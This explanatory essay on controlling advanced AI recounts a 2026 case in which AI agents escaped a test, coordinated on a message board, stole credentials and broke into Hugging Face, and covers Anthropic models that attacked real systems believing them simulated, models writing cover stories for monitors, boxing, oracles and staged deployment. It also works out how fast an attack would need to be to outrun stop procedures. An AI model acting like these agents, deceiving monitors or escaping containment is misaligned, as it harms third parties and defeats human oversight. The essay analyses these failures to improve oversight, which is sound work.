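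Counting from the agents' second escape, the attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July, but the behaviour behind it was at least two months old. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found 1,200 agents using the improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, and together the 1,200 sent 70,000 messages. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, doing much of this within 13 hours, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

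Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The alert of 19 July came six days after the break-in ended. It concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI and at first seemed unrelated to the break-in. Staff connected the two the next day, when they found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced during its own investigation.

OpenAI had earlier signals but didn't act on them effectively. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. The June alert reached the right people, and they correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run. But a hacking test should produce roughly this kind of suspicious network activity, so they may have found the alert easy to dismiss. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that some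 early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hugging Face's Clem Delangue told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, that closely watching agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

Which team receives an alert may also matter. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. A security team would naturally identify and close the flaw the agents had used, but it might not ask why the models had looked for flaws or whether they would do so again.

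Even after the alert that led to a stop, staff took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests on 19 July. During that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account. Stopping every version of the model took much longer. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all jobs using that family of research models, but it found another version and shut that down on 29 July.

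These agents were probably easier to catch than an AI trying to escape its overseers would be. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scoring system worked so that they could trick it.

### Restarting after an alarm

By 5 July, OpenAI's staff knew that agents had taken over an internal service. They took the service offline, fixed the flaw and tightened its rules. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again at 12:06 a.m. on 8 July.

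The repair closed the routes that staff had found, but OpenAI resumed testing without changing what had led the models to look for them. Some of the exercises were probably impossible, and the agents rarely gave up on them. OpenAI later discovered that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their surroundings. The agents that rebuilt the message board came from a model trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. The takeover was therefore evidence about the models as well as the service.

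Developers can waste a warning in the same way when they alter the model itself. Suppose a training method produces an aligned model 20% of the time, a misaligned model that sets off the tripwire 40% of the time, and a misaligned model that doesn't set it off 40% of the time. If developers make a change and try again after every alarm, they will eventually get a model that raises no alarm, but it will be aligned only a third of the time. This is better than the 20% without a tripwire, but after a long series of alarms they should have concluded that their method usually fails. Small changes could help even less if they are more likely to remove the visible sign of misalignment than its cause.

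A better restart rule would make developers explain why the alarm went off and then test the altered model in situations they had not used to fix it. They will be tempted to skip this because the AI does no useful work while it is stopped. *Superintelligence 13* notes that methods such as boxing and tripwires seem only to delay a superintelligence, which gives someone less careful time to build an unconstrained one. The delay still helps if people use it to find out what went wrong.

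### What OpenAI changed

Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring of written reasoning on internal coding and the training runs it considered riskiest. By 18 August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false.

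On 27 June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule a test should continue only if staff can show that the alarm is false. This is probably the most important change, because it limits the time for a decision and means that staff normally stop a test when in doubt. According to the August report, OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the paged staff don't respond, and it promises clearer rules on who may order a pause.

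OpenAI had gone further by November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use involving tools. OpenAI's announcement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, also covers isolating models from the internet during training. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI therefore no longer waits for a person to approve a stop when it sees this sign of danger.

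In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varied widely between jobs. The Next Web reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers and did not say how much of its total computing it monitors. If it monitored half, the overhead would be about 10% of the total, and it would grow as OpenAI monitored more.

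The incident suggests that monitoring is most useful on the hardest tasks and when agents have more time to work. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more time to work. If danger were as concentrated in the earlier example, monitoring only the riskiest 22% of runs would cut false alarms from 1,000 a day to 220 and still catch 84% of dangerous runs, compared with 90% for monitoring everything.

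### How fast an attack would have to be

These changes preserve the first move only if the overseers' total reaction time is shorter than the time an attack takes. Under OpenAI's new rules, the alert may take 30 minutes and the decision another 30. Control Room then halts the model's output within 35 seconds of the order, for a total of 60 minutes and 35 seconds. The real total could be longer, because the 30 minutes for the alert is a target and starts only when the monitoring detects something.

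The July attack was slow enough for these rules to work. OpenAI estimates that its August monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff could then have taken the full 30 minutes to decide and still had more than 23 hours left before the breach. This estimate is plausible because more than three days passed between the agents' second escape and the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data.

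However, OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident and improving its ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved, so the monitoring might do worse against unfamiliar behaviour. Paging someone also doesn't stop a test by itself. The June alert came two weeks before the breach, and the test continued.

The last stage of the attack was much faster. At 03:12 on 11 July, the agents were preparing the break-in that first succeeded, and by 04:38 they had internal data from Hugging Face. If monitoring had picked up nothing before those 86 minutes, the new rules would have left a margin of only about 25 minutes. A somewhat faster attack would have beaten them:

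| Response | Total time | Speed-up at which the same attack would win |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and human decision each take 30 minutes | 60 min 35 s | 1.4 times |
| Alert takes 30 minutes, then the stop is automatic | 30 min 35 s | 2.8 times |
| Detection is immediate and the stop is automatic | 35 s | 147 times |

The rules would therefore fail against any attack that takes less than about an hour from its first detectable sign, if staff use all the time they are allowed. With immediate detection and an automatic stop, an attack would have to finish in under 35 seconds to succeed. 凤凰网 reports that the 35-second delay comes from stored permissions that take time to expire, and that OpenAI wants to make the stop instant. An instant stop would greatly improve automatic stops, but would make very little difference while people may take half an hour to decide.

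An AI can take many actions in an hour. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) cites about 17,600 recovered agent actions over roughly four and a half days, an average of 2.7 a minute. At that rate, the agents could take about 165 actions in 60 minutes and 35 seconds, and one or two in 35 seconds. At ten times that speed, they could take about 1,650 in the longer period and 16 in the shorter.

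Both companies recovered from the breach of Hugging Face, so it was not a point of no return. An AI trying to put itself beyond its overseers' reach might need more time than these agents did, or much less. Control Room stops only output that a model produces on OpenAI's own machines. A program that an agent had already started elsewhere could keep running, and so could a copy of the model on someone else's computers.

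## Boxing an AI

Boxing is the attempt to confine an AI to its overseers' own machines, where it can communicate with the outside only through narrow, controlled channels. If the AI has never escaped, a stop order that reaches only those machines is enough, and the overseers can take as long as they like to decide whether to give one. If it does get out, escaping will have taken time, and it may have left signs that the overseers could notice.

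### Walls, channels and handicaps

Overseers can isolate an AI physically, for example by running it in one guarded building with no outside network cable or radio link. They can also limit the information that goes in or out, by letting the AI send only short text messages or by withholding news of the outside world. Stunting, which limits an AI's speed, memory or knowledge, changes the AI itself instead of its surroundings.

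Physical isolation gives overseers more time mostly because it keeps the whole system in one place, where they can still stop it by cutting the power. *Superintelligence 13* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to pulling the plug by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station.

Limiting how fast data can leave the box can delay an AI's escape. Suppose an AI's files total a million megabytes. Over a connection that carries 1,000 megabytes a second, the AI could copy itself out in about 17 minutes. If overseers cap the connection at one megabyte a second, copying takes eleven and a half days. But the cap hardly delays a message of a few kilobytes, which is long enough to ask somebody outside for help.

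Slowing the AI down also helps. In the earlier example of an AI copying itself out of a company, running the faster version at a tenth of its speed would lengthen the overseers' window from 30 minutes back to 300. The company would then wait ten days for work the AI could do in one day at full speed, which is hard to accept if its rivals don't have to wait.

Limiting what an AI knows is difficult. One commenter on *Superintelligence 13* proposed keeping an AI ignorant of computers, chip design and programming, and guessed that a moderately superintelligent one that escaped would need several weeks to learn hacking. Another replied that understanding structured code may be integral to general intelligence, so it might be impossible to remove. According to the reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, a strong AI may also infer a great deal from very little information. Withholding programming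 knowledge would also be commercially difficult today, since programming is one of the main things people pay AI companies for.

### An AI that only answers questions

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an oracle AI, which does nothing in the world except answer questions. People might ask it how to treat a disease, read the answer and decide whether to act on it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

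An oracle is dangerous because it can act on the world through its answers, as it does when engineers build a machine from its design without fully understanding it. Every useful answer has some influence, so overseers can't remove the oracle's influence without making it useless. They can restrict its answers, but each restriction also makes it less useful. Twenty yes-or-no answers have about a million possible combinations, while a 300-word reply with only 100 plausible choices for each word has 10^600 possible versions. The long reply could contain a cure or very effective manipulation, but twenty yes-or-no answers are probably too short for either.

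The trade-off is mildest where people can check an answer without trusting its source. If an oracle produces a mathematical proof, a small program can check each step and report only whether the proof is valid, so the overseers never have to read anything the oracle wrote. No such program exists for a vaccine design or an economic plan.

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) describes two ways to make better use of a narrow channel. One is to limit how much the oracle can say, for instance by having it choose from a list that people have written. A choice among 1,000 options carries only about as much information as ten yes-or-no answers. The other is to remove the oracle's reason to manipulate anybody. Suppose an oracle forecasts next month's wheat price and scores points for accuracy. If people read and act on its forecasts, it might score highest with a forecast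 that makes itself come true. So the designers choose a random 1% of forecasts that nobody sees until the month is over, and score the oracle only on those. Influencing readers then can't raise its score, and its best policy is to forecast what would happen if nobody read the answer.

The design is clever, but it works only for questions whose answers people can score later without having acted on them. It also depends on the oracle having no goal except a high score, which developers cannot yet guarantee.

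In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered the extreme case of this trade-off, in which advanced AIs are created inside a simulated world that no information can leave. He concluded that a truly leakproof world would be impossible or at least pointless, because an AI is of no use or interest to people unless they can observe it, and observing it lets out information that affects them. A perfect box would therefore keep its owners from learning whether the AI was dangerous, so they would never become better prepared to let it out.

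An AI that can communicate only by text might still persuade the person reading it to release it. Starting in 2002, Yudkowsky played the role of a boxed AI in text conversations with gatekeepers who doubted that an AI could persuade them to release it, and some of them let him out. The players kept the transcripts private, so the games show that confident gatekeepers can give in, but not what persuaded them or how often trained staff would give in.

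### Can a superintelligence be contained in principle?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the theory of computation to argue that no method would let overseers always determine, before an AI runs a program, whether the program would harm people.

The argument depends on Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will finish or run forever. Suppose such a predictor existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of what is predicted. The predictor would be wrong about this program, so a predictor that is always right cannot exist.

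Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose there is a checker that takes any program and its input, and always reports correctly whether running that program would harm people.
2. Choose any program P that only calculates and cannot hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program with two instructions. It runs P and then, once P has finished, does something harmful.
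4. The new program reaches the harmful instruction only if P finishes, so it harms people if P finishes and is harmless if P runs forever.
5. Run the checker on the new program. Its verdict reveals whether P ever finishes.
6. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for any P, which Turing proved impossible, so there can be no such checker.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" (2021) argues that limits on what computers can compute make total containment impossible in principle. The argument assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world.

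### What the proof leaves open

The proof applies as much to the programs on an ordinary phone as to a superintelligence, and nobody thinks phones are impossible to control. A web browser runs programs from strangers' websites without first proving them harmless, because it restricts what they can reach. That restriction sometimes fails, but not because of the halting problem. A box likewise limits what an AI can affect, so overseers don't have to predict everything the AI might do inside it.

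The theorem also does not rule out checking one particular system. We can tell without solving the halting problem that a program which doubles a number and prints the result will finish, or that a timer can stop a program after 1,000 steps. Engineers might be able to prove that a small gate program lets out only the words "yes" and "no", even if the AI behind the gate is too complicated to analyse. Nayebi's result about corrigible AIs similarly allows limited checks.

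A checker can also reject every program it cannot prove safe. Suppose overseers want to run 1,000 programs, of which 900 are harmless and 100 are not. The checker finds proofs of safety for 300 and rejects the other 700. It never approves a harmful program, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a checker, because it doesn't have to determine whether the programs it rejects are harmful. But the overseers lose 600 of the 900 harmless programs, so they give up usefulness for safety, as they did with the oracle.

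Another common reply is that real computers have finite memory, and the halting problem is solvable for finite machines. Overseers could in principle run the machine until it either stops or repeats an earlier state, in which case it will loop forever. This is correct but of little practical help, because a memory of just 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

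A bigger problem for real boxes is defining "something harmful". The proof assumes an instruction that hurts people, but overseers would need a definition of harm that a program could test, and whether an answer does harm usually depends on what its readers do next. Even if overseers proved that only "yes" could get through the gate, they could still be wrong to act on it.

### A connection nobody knew about

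The failures Anthropic found in 2026 had a much simpler cause than anything in computability theory. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic looked for cases in which its own models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A fuller assessment that Anthropic published in September added a fourth incident, from January. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs.

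All the tests came from the same outside partner, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of anything.

Anthropic traced the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the open connection. It listed several precautions, none of which requires new science, that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Staff could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began, watched the logs as the tests ran, or reviewed the records more thoroughly afterwards.

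Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, which was long enough for someone to step in. But Anthropic did not discover the January incident until August, and it found the other three, the earliest from April, only in late July. The two affected organisations it initially managed to reach had not noticed anything either. A box can give overseers hours or days more to act, but that does not help if they take months to detect a problem.

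Reading a sample of the records would probably have missed these runs. The July review found six of the seven among 141,006 runs. If they had been scattered at random, someone who read 1,000 records would have had about a 4% chance of finding even one. The review missed a set of records from tests with internet access, so the January incident escaped notice. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious.

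The September assessment says that the incidents would not have occurred if the isolation had worked as intended, but that secure infrastructure will always be only one of several necessary layers of defence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had been largely relying on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. If three independent layers each fail once in 1,000 runs, all three fail together once in a billion, but layers that rest on the same mistaken belief are not independent. Claude's instructions couldn't make up for the open connection, because whoever relied on them also believed that there was no connection.

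### When an AI believes it is in a box

Telling Claude that it was sealed off may have made things worse. Bostrom suggests that an AI that suspects it is in a simulation might behave well in case the people running the simulation reward it. In these incidents, the belief seems to have had the opposite effect, since a model has less reason to leave its targets alone if it thinks they aren't real.

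In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misled about where they were. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the model's record with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model did stop once it realised its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns.

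Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had tried to evade oversight or pursue a goal beyond the exercise, which makes another of its findings more worrying. It tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing real was at stake. The gatekeeper was a program, and apparently nobody was trying to fool it. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, did catch such behaviour reliably.

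Since August, Anthropic has asked its outside testers to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default, and to verify that the model is cut off before every test. The model's instructions should tell it what to do ("You should not access the internet") instead of making a claim that might be false. Testers should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, since a model that can't complete a task within the rules is more likely to look for a solution outside them. Anthropic also wants testers to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and preferably inside a second box, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. That should expose many ordinary mistakes, but a misaligned AI that found a way out would have a reason not to report it.

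### Training without the live internet

OpenAI now requires that its most advanced models be trained without access to the live internet. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that the company made this rule because of the present limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of the internet. OpenAI announced the rule in October, after pausing the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. The pause was prompted by another human error, a configuration error that EconoTimes reports allowed a research model to gain limited internet access.

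OpenAI stores a large collection of web pages on its own machines so that models that will later search the web can practise on copies, without being able to affect anyone else's websites. This is a good compromise for many tasks, but the copies cannot reproduce everything on the real internet, and a capable model might notice the differences. Good behaviour on the copies is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how the model will behave online.

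OpenAI relies on several barriers to isolate its experiments. It considers complete physical isolation infeasible for now because it needs outside services to run and monitor them. It has designed its network controls so that breaching one workload or supporting service should not be enough by itself to reach the internet.

OpenAI also has its strongest models test the containment continually by trying to escape or get online. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found weaknesses in the barriers, and that the company resumed training with stronger defences. But testers rarely find everything. If a box has ten flaws and the testers have a 90% chance of finding each one, there is still a 65% chance that they miss at least one. The model in training may also be more capable than the models that tested its box, and so might find flaws they missed. OpenAI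 does not claim that its barriers are impossible to breach.

Isolation also makes research slower and more expensive. In August, OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many jobs, it said, were still on hold until it could move them to safer environments. A company under less pressure to be careful might not have accepted such costs and delays.

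### When the AI has to be connected

OpenAI's rules require the strictest isolation for models in training and testing. EconoTimes reports that once a model has passed further checks, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems. This order makes sense because overseers know least about a model while they are still building it. But an AI planning a treacherous turn does not need to break out of the box if it can get people to let it out by behaving well.

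Commercial pressure also pushes companies to give AIs more access. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have "rejected out of hand" giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine. It says better safeguards have made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do keeps growing with the models' abilities and access. If, for example, the yearly chance of a failure fell from 1% to 0.1% but the possible damage rose from $1 million to $50 million, the expected yearly loss would rise from $10,000 to $50,000. Anthropic still thinks the case for wider use is much stronger than the case against it, provided that products can be made safe, because the benefits lost by not using such capable agents are growing too.

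A boxed AI could do some valuable work without a connection, such as looking for errors in a proof, examining code for security flaws, or helping researchers understand other models. *Superintelligence 13* raises the possibility that a boxed AI could be almost as useful as an unconstrained one that shared our goals, or could at least help people reach a more stable situation. That seems optimistic for a superintelligence, because its most useful answers would be the hardest to check, but it is a good reason to keep an AI boxed for any job that allows it.

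The benefit of such partial boxing depends on what is wrong with the AI. Suppose a company gives an AI 1,000 tasks a day, of which only 100 need the live internet, and the AI does something reckless in one out of every 100,000 tasks it performs while connected. If the company connects the AI for every task, it will have an accident every 100 days on average. If it connects the AI only when necessary, it will have one every 1,000 days, which is a large improvement in exchange for some inconvenience.

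Suppose the AI is waiting for a chance to put itself beyond its overseers' reach, and one connected task in 100 offers a usable opening. It gets an opening about every two and a half hours if every task is connected, and one a day if only the necessary tasks are. The box cuts the number of openings by 90%, but the AI needs only one, so the box delays it by less than a day.

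## Staged deployment

A box gives little protection once an AI needs outside access to do its job, so overseers have to decide how much access to allow and when. Staged deployment means widening an AI's use in steps. Overseers take each step only after they have judged the previous one safe and while they can still reverse it.

### From GPT-2 to present practice

OpenAI made staged deployment well known in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It published versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had released their own version of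 the full model, so the public went without a model of that size for about six months instead of nine.

Each GPT-2 release was also permanent, because anybody could download the model and OpenAI could not take it back. OpenAI and Anthropic now let customers send requests to their strongest models without handing over the models themselves, so they can still withdraw one after release. A new model typically goes through something like these stages:

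| Stage | Who uses the AI | What overseers can learn | What they can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Researchers | How it handles prepared tasks | Nearly everything, if the isolation holds |
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Faults in real work | Access, but only the damage they notice |
| Limited partners | Chosen organisations | Faults in unfamiliar settings | Access |
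| General release | Anyone | Rare faults and misuse | Access, at the cost of disrupting customers |
| Wider autonomy | People who give it longer tasks and check less | How it behaves over days | Its permissions, but not what it has already done |

The case for staged deployment depends on four claims: that each stage reveals faults the previous one missed, that people can recover from those faults, that good behaviour at one stage is evidence of good behaviour at the next, and that overseers will stop when a stage goes badly.

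### Finding faults while use is limited

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which staged deployment worked. The company gave a limited group of staff monitored access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, and the model did things that existing tests had not caught. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a barrier, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

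OpenAI withdrew access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. When staff replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and staff judged what the safeguards missed to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

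Wider use can also reveal faults that are too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 10,000 tasks. Testers who run 1,000 tasks have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. If partners then run 100,000 tasks, they will almost certainly see it, probably about ten times. But they find the fault by suffering the harm, so the method is good only if each occurrence does limited damage.

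### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with AI laws in California and the European Union, divides the risk of losing control into three tiers. One of its examples for the lowest tier is a model that can tell, if prompted, that it is being evaluated. In the highest tier, overseers can't reliably rule out that the model is evading control, even by monitoring its written reasoning.

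Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites unnamed sources who say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" to satisfy monitors. Her Axios report gives no rates, so it is hard to know how common this is. Models can also mistake a real setting for a simulated one, as Anthropic's did with real companies.

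Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Testers would measure a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true one. They could correct for this if they knew how often the model recognised their tests, but they usually don't. Tests of ability have a similar problem, because a model might do badly on purpose. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's safety rules, suggests either finding a way of testing that overcomes this or assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

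Limited real use partly addresses test recognition, since the tasks are real and the model has less reason to dismiss them. It helps much less against an AI that is waiting for a chance to win. Such an AI only needs to distinguish situations where it would be caught from those where it could win, whether or not they are tests.

### What overseers can take back

Withdrawing a model stops it from doing more, but doesn't undo what it has already done. In one of the failures OpenAI describes, the long-running model was supposed to report its results only in the company's internal chat, but it also posted them on a public website. Staff quickly closed the post, but several people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. A model from Anthropic picked it up too.

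The spread of a better way to train a small language model hurt nobody. If the model had posted stolen passwords or a copy of its own weights, OpenAI could have closed the post just as quickly and still been too late. So to judge whether a stage is reversible, overseers have to consider the worst thing the AI could do during it, which is harder than checking that they can switch off access.

### Whether one stage predicts the next

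A model that has done well under close supervision may behave differently when it has more users, more permissions or more time. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of trying something forbidden in each hour of work. It will do so in one out of 1,000 one-hour tasks, but in nearly one out of ten 100-hour tasks. The real increase could be larger, because OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions.

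Small steps help a great deal with accidental faults like these. Developers can go from one-hour tasks to three-hour tasks, see what changes, and go back if necessary. Small steps protect less against a treacherous turn, since one extra permission might let the AI win. A clean record from earlier stages would then entirely predate what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try.

### The stage before any release

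Developers mostly order the stages by how many people could be affected, so internal use comes near the beginning. But internal use may be the most dangerous stage for keeping the first move, because staff use the newest and least understood models and may give them access to the company's code, computers and research. An AI could use that access to weaken its monitoring, copy its own weights or influence the training of its successor.

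The 2026 incidents support this objection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from an internal test with some safeguards turned off, a stage that was supposed to come before internal use. OpenAI staff traced the attack to the company's own agents on 20 July. The same day, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, for which staging had worked during internal use.

Companies have been slow to reflect this in their rules. The processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models it has released externally, and only "in some cases" to internal use. The *Preparedness Framework* does require safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model whose hacking ability is rated High, the lower of the framework's two danger levels.

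In February 2026, safety experts said OpenAI had failed to apply even that rule to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the rule covered only models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, asking where those safeguards were in July, since the models that hacked Hugging Face had plainly worked independently for days.

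OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, it says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls the safety case an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

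### Deciding in advance when to stop

People find it hard to stop a project once they have a promising model and a release date. Capability thresholds are meant to help by committing a developer in advance to stop or add safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of ability. A threshold can apply to a model that has done nothing wrong, whereas a tripwire is triggered by a model's behavior.

The *Preparedness Framework* sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards even during development.

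Developers have to set a threshold well below the level that is dangerous. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. Suppose tests measure 80% of a model's true ability, the developer tests every four weeks, and ability doubles every 16 weeks. If a model scores just under the threshold, its true ability may be 25% above it. By the next test it will have improved by 19%, which puts it at almost 1.5 times the threshold. To be safe, the developer would have to set the threshold at about two-thirds of the dangerous level. If ability doubled every four weeks, the threshold would have to be at 40%.

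OpenAI's threshold for Critical self-improvement could trigger particularly late. One sign that a model has reached it is that the model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. If overseers waited three months to be sure, models would already have advanced three generations. OpenAI also lists an earlier sign, an AI research agent better than human scientists, which would be much more useful if staff could agree on when they had one.

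The abilities that matter most for the first move have no such threshold. OpenAI put resisting shutdown, self-replication and undermining safeguards in a separate group for further research. If a model has High or Critical ability in another area, its safeguards must withstand any of these abilities that testers find. But no stated level of skill at resisting shutdown would by itself make OpenAI halt development.

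### The argument over "Critical"

A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at that point until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

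After the attack on Hugging Face, several safety experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have crossed this threshold. Johnson thought a plain reading supported that view, but he saw room for dispute because it was unclear whether the flaws the agents had used covered "all severity levels". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this attack did not count, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold and said it was conducting a review.

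Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack. The post did not explain why the attack fell short of Critical. An attack on one company would not show that a model could break into many systems, which is one definition of Critical, but it matches the other definition much more closely: a new kind of attack in pursuit of a general goal. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first of the company's models to meet the threshold.

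OpenAI was right to act when it could not rule out the danger, because it began taking extra precautions more than three weeks before it was sure. The threshold's requirements are less clear. OpenAI had promised to halt until it had *specified* adequate safeguards, which might mean little more than writing them down. Elsewhere, the framework requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, which is a stronger condition. In practice, OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue.

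OpenAI also judges its own compliance. A group of its leaders recommends what to do, top leadership can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work on several occasions that summer and autumn:

| When | What prompted it | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|---|
| July | The attack on Hugging Face | Research runs of its frontier models that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet |
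| From 7 August | Possible Critical ability in Astra | Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Both of these, and rapid progress in its research | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release |
| 20 September to 1 October | A research model reached the internet during training | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |

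Forlini reported in August that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety concerns. When the two-week pause ended, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs. So at least one leading developer will stop valuable work when warned, even if no law requires it, though the warnings in this case included a real attack on another company.

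The September escape happened about a month after OpenAI announced its stronger defences. A model in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The escape showed that the first assumption was wrong. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had also failed.

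OpenAI stopped the affected run but decided to pause the other work only about five days later, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). By then the company was also reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. It resumed training on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

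### Anthropic's restricted releases

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April 2026, when it judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

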